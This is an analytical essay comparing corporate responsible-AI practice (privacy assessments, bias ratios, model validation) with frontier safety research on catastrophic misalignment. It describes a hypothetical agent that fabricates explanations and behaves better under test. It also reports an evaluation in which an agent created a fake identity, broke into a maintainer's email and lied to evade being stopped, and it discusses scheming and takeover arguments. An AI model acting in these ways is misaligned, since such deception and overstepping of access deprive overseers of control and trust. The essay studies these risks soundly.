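People who lead responsible AI work don't always have the power to act on it, and many practitioners had little formal authority a few years ago. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Eleven were volunteers who worked on responsible AI outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

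One person who raised concerns about unfair algorithms kept hearing the question "Whose job is this?" Companies mostly acted after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators, so some practitioners got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Whether managers listened often depended on seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team reported seeing ethical problems while more senior people made the decisions.

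Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed a fictional company based on the interviews. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, with no way for other interests to overrule them.

The same interviews slightly support the idea that occupation shapes how people see AI risk. Project managers described their responsible AI work in terms of product life cycles and industry trends, while lawyers spoke of ethical guidelines and governance. But they may have been describing the same risks in different words. Rakova and colleagues found many interviewees through personal recommendations, so their numbers can't show how common volunteering was across companies.

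Two later studies of technology companies found similar weaknesses. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, described "ethics entrepreneurs" who tried to establish new practices in companies that prioritised product launches and measurable targets. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on, and they took a personal risk when they raised ethical problems. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that AI ethics staff had little authority over products and made more progress when they presented concerns as regulatory or product-quality issues. Other concerns, such as whether a lawful and well-made product should exist at all, were harder to press.

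Official roles have probably replaced volunteers at many companies. In the Stanford survey, the share of companies where no function had primary responsibility fell from 9% to 5% in a year, and the share with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. Authority seems to have improved less, at least by 2024, when 44% of the IAPP's respondents said the lack of a clear mandate was an obstacle to reporting on AI governance, and more than a third said the AI governance function lacked representation at senior levels.

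Advisory control is the Abbott settlement that best describes how these teams relate to the engineers and managers who build products. The teams interpret the law, ask for changes and refer difficult cases upwards. At Mastercard, a core team screens AI projects and sends any that are potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders. The chief privacy officer co-chairs that council, so the privacy department has real influence, but it shares the decision with other departments. In 2024, 39% of organisations in the IAPP survey had an AI governance committee of some kind.

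Responsible AI teams are subordinate to senior executives. The most senior AI governance employee reports to the general counsel or head of legal in 23% of organisations, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. Where legal and compliance leads AI governance, the share reporting to the general counsel rises to 56%. A team that reports to the general counsel can draw on the general counsel's authority, but more easily for legal risks than for risks that no law covers.

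A responsible AI team would have full control only if it could block a launch the business wanted. None of the seven companies in the IAPP's case studies describes a team doing this, although companies have little reason to publicise it.

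## Why do these teams treat AI risk as bias, privacy and model risk?

Privacy officers, employment lawyers and bank model validators all had working methods before their companies bought AI systems, each with its own form of what Abbott calls diagnosis, inference and treatment. People given a new responsibility tend to start with the method they know. These methods detect privacy breaches, biased selection and unreliable estimates, but a misaligned model could pass all of these checks.

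### Privacy: the impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A bank that wants an AI system to decide loan applications will usually need one. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Staff describe the processing: which data the system uses, where the data comes from, who sees it and what the bank wants it for.
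2. They judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the system scores applicants almost as well without their location history, the bank should leave it out.
3. They assess the risks to the people whose data it is, such as a refusal that rests on somebody else's debt.
4. They choose measures to reduce those risks, such as deleting data sooner or having a person review refusals.
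5. The data protection officer, if the bank has one, gives advice. If the risk would still be high after the measures, the bank must consult the regulator before it starts.

The bank also has to review the assessment when the risk changes. The second and third steps require the most professional judgement, because two competent privacy officers can disagree about whether a purpose justifies using the data.

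This method extends to AI with little effort. Troester-Falk notes that the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, mapped its existing seven-part accountability framework directly onto AI systems in 2024. The same article suggests that privacy staff help write a requirement to monitor AI systems for "alignment with applicable law". Frontier safety researchers use "alignment" to mean that an AI system's goals match what its developers intended.

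### Bias: the four-fifths rule

US employers have had a standard check for biased hiring since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The best-known part of the guidelines is the four-fifths rule, which covers race, sex and ethnic group in the 2024 edition of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

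Suppose an AI screen passes 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 90 of 200 from another. The pass rates are 30% and 45%, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. To meet the threshold, the screen would have to pass 72 applicants from the first group, or 36%.

The ratio alone can't show whether the screen treats the groups differently, because small samples can produce large gaps by chance. If the screen had passed 6 of 20 people in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the ratio would be the same. But a gap that large would occur about four times in ten even if the screen treated both groups alike, compared with two or three times in a thousand for the larger sample. The guidelines allow for this, and they still count a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant.

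An employer whose screen fails can validate it, for instance by showing that scores predict job performance, or switch to an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. Employers should keep selection records by race, sex and ethnic group available for inspection. If they don't, and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The federal government is now abandoning this approach. It opposes disparate-impact liability, which makes employers legally responsible for practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. A 2025 executive order, quoted in the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), made it US policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact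 Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, citing the June opinion. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 eliminates disparate impact liability in lending, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has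 gone to the White House for review.

But the statute hasn't changed. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims over hiring, and that a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. It suggests that employers keep analysing their data but route the analysis through lawyers, so that attorney–client privilege protects it. An employer that follows this advice gives its lawyers more control over bias testing.

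The remedy has also become riskier. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, an employer discriminates if it changes a neutral screen to alter the racial balance. A responsible AI team can still calculate the 0.67, but deciding what to do about it is now harder.

### Model risk: independent validation

Banks developed the most demanding of these methods. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026, the agencies replaced it with a version that leaves out generative and agentic AI, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

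The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces the 2011 text, defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data "into quantitative estimates". Credit scoring fits this definition. Model risk arises mainly when the model is wrong or when people use a sound model for something it doesn't suit, such as scoring small businesses with a model built for households.

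Validation checks for both, and the bank should generally assign it to people who neither built the model nor use it. They examine the model's theory, data and assumptions. Once the model is in use, they monitor it, including how often staff override its output, since frequent overrides suggest a problem with the model. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

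For example, suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers, or about 20, will default. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the number will usually fall between 11 and 29. If 40 default, the validators have to find out why. They may discover that the model is wrong, or that a factory where many of the borrowers worked has closed.

The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and one whom managers can ignore lacks influence. Under the guidance, the bank should give its control staff authority to restrict a model's use, and should reject a model whose flaws are too severe to fix. On paper, this is much closer to full control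 than the advisory role most responsible AI teams have, but the guidance doesn't show how often validators reject models.

Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy. A vendor may keep its code secret, so the bank has to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond and on comparing the model with others. Banks should also keep an inventory of all their models, with their purposes, restrictions and validation dates, and enough documentation for an outsider to understand how each one works.

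### A misaligned model on the same forms

In all three methods, staff examine a named system with a stated use and look for harm to a person or a loss to the bank. They apply tests or criteria, and a regulator, a court or a bank examiner may later want to see the file.

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model as an agent that matches payments to invoices and explains any discrepancies. In training, graders preferred tidy reports, so when the model can't explain a discrepancy, it sometimes invents a reason and closes the case. It does this less often when the task looks like a test.

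A privacy officer can complete the impact assessment accurately without discovering any of this. The form states the bank's purpose, and no step covers the goals the model learned. The officer then looks for risks to the people whose data the agent handles, but an invented explanation may cost the bank money for months before it affects a customer.

The four-fifths rule doesn't apply because the agent isn't selecting anybody. If the bank used the same model to screen job applicants, the model might pass every group at nearly the same rate and still produce fabricated explanations for its decisions.

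Model validators would get furthest. Their first difficulty is that a written explanation is not a quantitative estimate, so the system may not meet the definition of a model, although the 2011 guidance also recommended rigorous controls for more qualitative methods. If they validated it anyway, they would struggle to assess its theory and assumptions, because the vendor may not know why it behaves as it does.

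Outcomes analysis would probably miss the problem as well. If the agent invents an explanation once in every 10,000 cases and the validators check 500, they have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the agent handles 2,000 cases a day, it will produce a false explanation about every five days. A larger sample would help if the failures came at random, but test cases reveal much less about a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Checking live cases would be more informative, but somebody would have to redo the agent's work to find the false explanations.

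Several of the usual remedies would still limit the damage. The privacy officer could restrict which accounts the agent can read, and the validators could require a person to approve large write-offs. But none of these methods gives staff a reason to ask whether the model is concealing something, so the bank would adopt those limits only if some other risk justified them.

### The frameworks companies follow

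Two voluntary frameworks organise much of this work, and both could cover misalignment, but neither names it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. That list covers the specialisms of a bank's model validators, privacy officers and discrimination lawyers.

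NIST's 2023 framework does not list loss of control or deception by a model. Its closest advice is that companies should be able to shut down or override a system that departs from its intended function. That is a sensible remedy for misalignment, but it depends on somebody noticing the departure. The twelve risk headings in NIST's 2024 companion document for generative AI include help with chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control or deception by the model.

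ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company has to assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on individuals, groups and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets these requirements. An annex suggests objectives such as fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and security, and lists sources of risk. Of these sources, "level of automation" comes closest to loss of control.

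Both frameworks leave a company to identify the risks that matter in its own case, and misalignment can be among them. But the staff who draw up the list will mostly include risks they know how to assess. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate even if nobody there had considered whether a model might deceive its users.

### Training, incentives and time

Interviews with practitioners support part of this argument. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Engineers leaned towards technical fixes, such as new training data or filters, while ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the product's interface, company policy or education. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm and engineers from failure.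 Abbott's theory predicts this difference, and it is better evidence than the differences in vocabulary that Rakova and colleagues found, because people with different training chose different remedies. Most interviewees worked at large technology companies, so banks and insurers may differ.

Incentives narrowed the choice further. Companies judged product teams on launches, and an ethics analyst described the job as "not revenue generating work" that could hold up a launch. Ethical review was sometimes optional. Responsibility for checking a shared dataset could be unclear, and people who did check a component could lack the power to act on what they found. One programme manager described teams having to decide for themselves what was fair enough, and raised the worry "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

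Teams were also short of time. A research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing how a product could go wrong. Under that pressure, a team will probably choose an existing test over an open-ended investigation. The interviewees said that quantitative tests can't capture diffuse, long-term effects, and that after a launch they had no rigorous way to find such risks unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

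Rismani and colleagues also asked the practitioners about two methods from safety engineering. In the first, failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists how each part of a system could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and, in the usual version, difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the scores to set priorities. A biased filter might score 6 × 7 × 3 = 126. A deceptive agent might score 9 for severity and 9 for difficulty of detection, but nobody has good data on the likelihood. The agent ranks below the filter if the team guesses 1 for likelihood, for a score of 81, and above it if the team guesses 2, for a score of 162.

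The second method, system-theoretic process analysis, doesn't require the team to estimate a likelihood. The team starts with the losses it wants to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, and considers what would happen if each control action were missing, wrong or badly timed. For the payments agent, the diagram would show that the bank learns about the agent's work mainly from the agent's own reports. An analyst could spot that weakness without having heard of misalignment, which suggests that the method affects which risks a team finds.

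The practitioners thought both methods could give their work useful structure, but Rismani and colleagues expected the methods to be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The practitioners had no safety engineering expertise and were giving first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

### The case for concentrating on these harms

Responsible AI teams may still be right to spend most of their time on bias, privacy and model risk. These harms happen now, to people who can complain and sometimes sue. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss hiring discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday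 accused of AI bias in job screening*). The claims are unproven, but companies that use such software have good reason to test it.

A deployer can also do more about these harms. It can change the data it feeds into a hiring screen, move the pass mark or stop using the screen, but it can't retrain a frontier model or inspect how the developer trained it. If a privacy team of five spent half its time on misalignment, it would probably learn little that the developer didn't already know and review fewer of the systems that are harming people today.

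This argument is partly circular, because the harms people count are the ones with a test and a legal claim attached. A company that measures selection rates every quarter will find bias more often than deception, even if both are common. The argument is strong for a hiring screen, because existing methods cover its main dangers well. It is weaker for an agent that closes payment discrepancies, because the developer never sees the bank's ledger and only the bank can check whether the agent's explanations are true.

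## Why do frontier safety researchers concentrate on catastrophic misalignment?

Frontier safety researchers see a payments agent that invents explanations mainly as a sign of how training can go wrong. The bank loses some money, but a far more capable model with the same fault might cause irreversible harm by deceiving people. Researchers concentrate on that possibility partly because the field's founders and funders already believed that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and they tend to recruit people who agree. The researchers also argue that loss of control is the largest risk from AI, and some prominent scientists now think the danger is close.

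### How the field formed

Worry about catastrophic misalignment is older than the field of frontier safety research. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more efficient, "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer.

Organised research began about forty years later. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Many leading researchers say his writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them to the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. The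 same year Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues published a paper about accidents in real-world AI systems, which set the field's early technical agenda. The paper used a cleaning robot as its running example.

Most academics avoided the subject of catastrophic misalignment. Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that human extinction from AI had long been taboo and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. As late as February 2023, Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, warned a workshop audience that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end". Career incentives therefore can't explain why the first researchers chose this problem, because for most of them it was a bad career move.

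*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), a sociological study by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Two of those colleagues also wrote *Minimum Viable Ethics*, the study of AI ethics staff with little authority over products. The 2024 paper traces AI safety to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time or money, and to the study of existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI safety joined the two because people who want to do the most good, and think AI might cause such a catastrophe, have an obvious reason to work on preventing it.

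The study then looks at four ways in which the community spreads these ideas:

- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice turn an interested student into a colleague. The study imagines one who joins a reading group, finds the forums and takes a job building language models.
- **Forecasting.** Estimates of when AI will match human abilities give newcomers a sense of urgency.
- **Research papers.** These turn a moral concern into technical problems that a computer scientist can work on.
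- **Prize competitions.** Cash prizes pay outsiders to think about the field's questions. One contest offered $20,000 for arguments for AI safety.

The study describes one community in detail and omits parallel ones by design, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, academic AI ethics. In an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and some recipients thought of it as just another grant. The study appeared in a journal issue whose editors had gathered work that other venues found too critical, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. This resembles the closeness that critics complain of in AI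 safety, though it doesn't make the study's findings wrong.

The community the paper describes hardly responded to it, at least on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction there, the post drew three comments, none of which disputed or accepted the findings. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't find the main point, the person who had posted it replied that it was someone else's paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

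### How researchers diagnose and treat misalignment

Frontier safety researchers have their own version of Abbott's diagnosis, inference and treatment. They diagnose mostly by evaluation, which means giving a model tasks and watching what it does. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys the methods. Some evaluations are standard sets of questions, such as requests for help in making a dangerous chemical. In others, called red-teaming, testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to provoke the model.

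Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports on an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. A lawyer would look at the break-in, but the important facts for a safety researcher are that the agent hid what it had done and lied to a person who could have stopped it.

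Other evidence comes from laboratory experiments. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* describes how Owain Evans's team gave a language model a small amount of narrow training and found that it then praised dictators and offered malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Evans calls this emergent misalignment.

Inferring from such a result how a future model will behave is the hardest and most disputed part of the work. The argument is usually based on how models are trained. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If cheating sometimes scores well, training may produce a model that pursues the score, or something that goes with it, rather than what its developers wanted. A more capable model trained in the same way could have the same tendency and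 be much better at hiding it. On this reasoning, the GitHub episode reflects a problem with a training method that every frontier developer uses.

The same behaviour may have other explanations. An agent given a challenge may treat it as a game in which anything is allowed, and testers choose situations likely to provoke misbehaviour. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare the study of scheming, in which models covertly pursue their own aims, with research on ape language fifty years ago. They think worried people tend to read too much into odd behaviour, and note that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. I find the GitHub case harder to dismiss than a single strange answer, because the agent kept up the deception over several steps. But one episode can't show how common such behaviour is, or that training for reward caused it.

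Models may behave better when they are being tested, and interpretability researchers try to get around this by examining the calculations inside them. If researchers could tell which procedure a model follows, they could distinguish an honest model from one that merely passes the tests.

Developers treat misalignment mostly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. According to Field, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard it as a temporary fix because it rewards answers that people like rather than the goals they intended. RLHF also depends on raters who can recognise a good answer.

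Researchers are therefore working on scalable oversight, which means supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. In one technique, debate, a model gives an answer and defends it against a second system, often a copy of itself, while a person judges who won. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't have assessed the answer alone can still tell whether the model defended it successfully.

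Researchers can test whether a technique like this works with a method called sandwiching. For example, they might use a model that knows more medicine than a layperson but less than a doctor. The layperson uses the technique to try to get reliable answers from the model, and the doctor marks them. If the answers are good, the technique may also work in subjects where no human expert exists to mark them. This is an extrapolation, and it could fail if the model has learned to deceive whoever judges its answers.

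Nobody in the field has solved misalignment. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than humans at almost everything. In Abbott's terms, the work therefore remains professional, because it depends on expert judgement. An employer can have a junior analyst apply the four-fifths rule in a spreadsheet, but interpreting a strange result from an AI agent still takes someone who can argue for what caused it.

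### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The large AI companies have made one part of this work routine. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Staff test each new model, compare the results with the thresholds and apply the corresponding safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their newest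 models had reached a biological threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A biased hiring screen falls well short of that threshold, even if it seriously harms the people it rejects.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for misalignment, only thresholds that measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI puts models hiding their abilities during tests and undermining safeguards in a secondary list of research topics. A payments agent that invents explanations could stay below every threshold, just as it could pass a bank's impact assessment. The frameworks are better suited to misuse, where the danger comes from a person and the model only has to be capable enough to help.

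Thresholds also depend on a company following its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance at the companies are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

### Funders, jobs and access

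Belief may explain why the field's founders chose this work, but the field now also offers money, jobs and prestige. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Donors with similar views fund much of the training for new researchers. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

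Safety researchers do not seem to simply follow the grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, changes that should shift the research agenda if donors set it. But the paper also finds that funding and research seldom coincide. Interpretability gets about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, although a count of grants would miss the large amount of interpretability work that AI companies pay for through salaries.

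Hiring probably narrows the field more than funding does. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. With so many applicants, choosing somebody familiar is easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" who needs vetting. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of the field, acknowledges a similar bias in its sample, since everyone approached was at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk. A manager who hires through acquaintances will tend to build a team that shares this view.

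The best models are closed to outsiders, and Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study them, though some employees report little more access than academics have. Companies also influence what their researchers study. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people took on. A former researcher said the same company asked for much less evidence when a paper claimed that AI would go well. Such pressure should discourage work on catastrophe, so it can't explain the focus on catastrophic misalignment. A company may still gain from that focus, because a warning about dangerous AI also suggests that its product is powerful and that it is the right company to build it.

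Frontier safety researchers gain status mainly from others in their field. To post on the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how LessWrong's readers vote posts up or down and its moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand.

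Interpretability looks like the kind of pure work Abbott would expect such a community to admire. In an essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in its most ambitious form "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. But Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this work around the time of the essay, so prestige hasn't been enough to sustain it everywhere.

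Transformer's larger complaint is that ideas in the field don't get enough scrutiny. One reason researchers avoid conventional journals and conferences is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Krueger collected other reasons, including "We don't know how to write ML papers" and that everyone worth talking to was already a colleague. Transformer published a reply from a reader who agreed and added that the field also communicates poorly with outsiders. The reader argued that climate scientists made their research understandable, while safety researchers release raw technical papers and appeal to calculations about billions of future lives.

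All this explains fairly well why people in the field seldom meet a colleague who rejects its premise, but not why the premise has persuaded people whose careers don't depend on the field. Hinton made his reputation in neural networks decades before these funders existed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in an interview that a one-in-ten chance of human extinction was "not unreasonable".

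### The researchers' own reason

Safety researchers would give a simpler answer, which is that the danger is large, growing and neglected. Christiano has set out the case most fully this year. He led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues as follows:

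1. AI may soon do AI research without human help. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Better AI would then produce more and better AI researchers, who would improve AI further. If that loop is strong enough, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade.
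3. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead them to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. Recent incidents suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility.
4. Rapid progress would make alignment harder and failure more costly at the same time. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, people will probably lose control of it for good, and most of them could die.

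Much of the argument depends on the second step, and Christiano calls the evidence for it very uncertain. If limits on computing power or diminishing returns slow the loop, developers will have years rather than months to find and fix faults.

Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and described these figures as statements of subjective belief, not the output of a model. He was more worried by 10 November, when he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect shortly before "something really bad". A few days later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member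 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that one reason was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

Some coverage misreported these numbers. Wilkins (2026) opens *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds available. But Christiano's coin-flip estimate applied only if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His 20% figure from the same lecture covered a wider set of outcomes within a year, including collateral damage.

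A rough calculation shows why the argument is so persuasive to people who accept its premises. If a takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people, Christiano's 15% estimate implies 600 million expected deaths. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the figure is still 60 million. Sceptics who argue only for a lower probability therefore won't change many minds. They have to show either that the risk is negligible or that research can't reduce it.

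Whether AI safety is neglected depends on what it is compared with. Evans says that far fewer resources go into safety than into making AI more capable. But safety isn't obviously neglected compared with AI ethics, since the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller counted were split almost evenly between the two. The claim that safety is neglected is most convincing for the problem of controlling systems that are smarter than their supervisors.

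Critics object to the standard of proof. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the field has no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites it. They wrote the essay for the website of their company, Mechanize. By their own account, critics expect the company's work to destroy the world, so the three have a stake in the answer. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to the idea that only empirical evidence counts. That objection is partly right, because nobody can observe a takeover in advance and then decide whether to prevent it, but several steps in Christiano's argument can be tested. Researchers should lower their estimates if automated research runs into diminishing returns, or if more capable models turn out to cheat less under the same training.

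Wilkins also questions why somebody who believes all this would sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano answers that OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it responds well, and that joining is not an endorsement. He also thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and admits that few people agree.

### A broad definition and a narrower practice

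Even if the argument is right, it doesn't follow that AI safety should cover only catastrophic misalignment. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field uses two definitions. Its members often say that AI safety aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include bias and breaches of privacy, but in practice many treat it as the study of catastrophic harm from future systems. The Alignment Forum's main stated reason for existing, for example, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

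The evidence consists of selected definitions and mission statements, some of which can be read another way. When the researcher Richard Ngo writes about "AGI safety" (the safety of AI with human-level general abilities), Harding and Kirk-Giannini take the term as a name for the whole field, but Ngo may have meant a specialty within it.

They want researchers to adopt the broad definition in practice. It shows that philosophical work on power-seeking and engineering work on detecting unusual inputs share the aim of preventing harm. They also expect its adoption to reduce harm, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. The definition would still leave out some concerns, such as giving a rejected applicant a way to challenge a decision, which may be a matter of justice even if it prevents no future harm.

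From Abbott's point of view, a profession can claim more work than it does. English solicitors, for example, kept formal control of conveyancing while their clerks did it. If safety researchers likewise claim to cover every harm from AI but work on only a few, a government that sets up an AI safety body may suppose that it has dealt with bias as well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't dwell on this risk.

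People who build aircraft and power stations see the history the other way round. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Compared with that definition, human extinction and systemic injustice are both recent additions to the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli call this spread to new kinds of harm horizontal creep. They also describe vertical creep, in which the word spreads to milder harms, such as a chatbot making its users anxious.

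Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether widening the meaning of "AI safety" is good. A wider meaning gives companies a reason to consider more kinds of harm and to specify which ones they have dealt with. It also leads to disputes over whose problems belong under the term. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti, whom they quote, compares the widening to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well as injuries. Their evidence that the meaning has changed over time is weaker than their evidence that it varies, because they start from another field's definition rather than an earlier meaning of "AI safety".

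### Where the focus has widened

Frontier safety researchers no longer work only on misalignment. Cyberattack and biological misuse now have their own thresholds, and theft has become a central worry. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a rival can steal a model, a company that slows down for safety may only give that rival the lead.

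These additions bring safety researchers into areas where security specialists and biologists already work. They suit the field's methods because testers can measure whether a model helps with an attack much as they measure any other ability. They also keep the field focused on very large harms.

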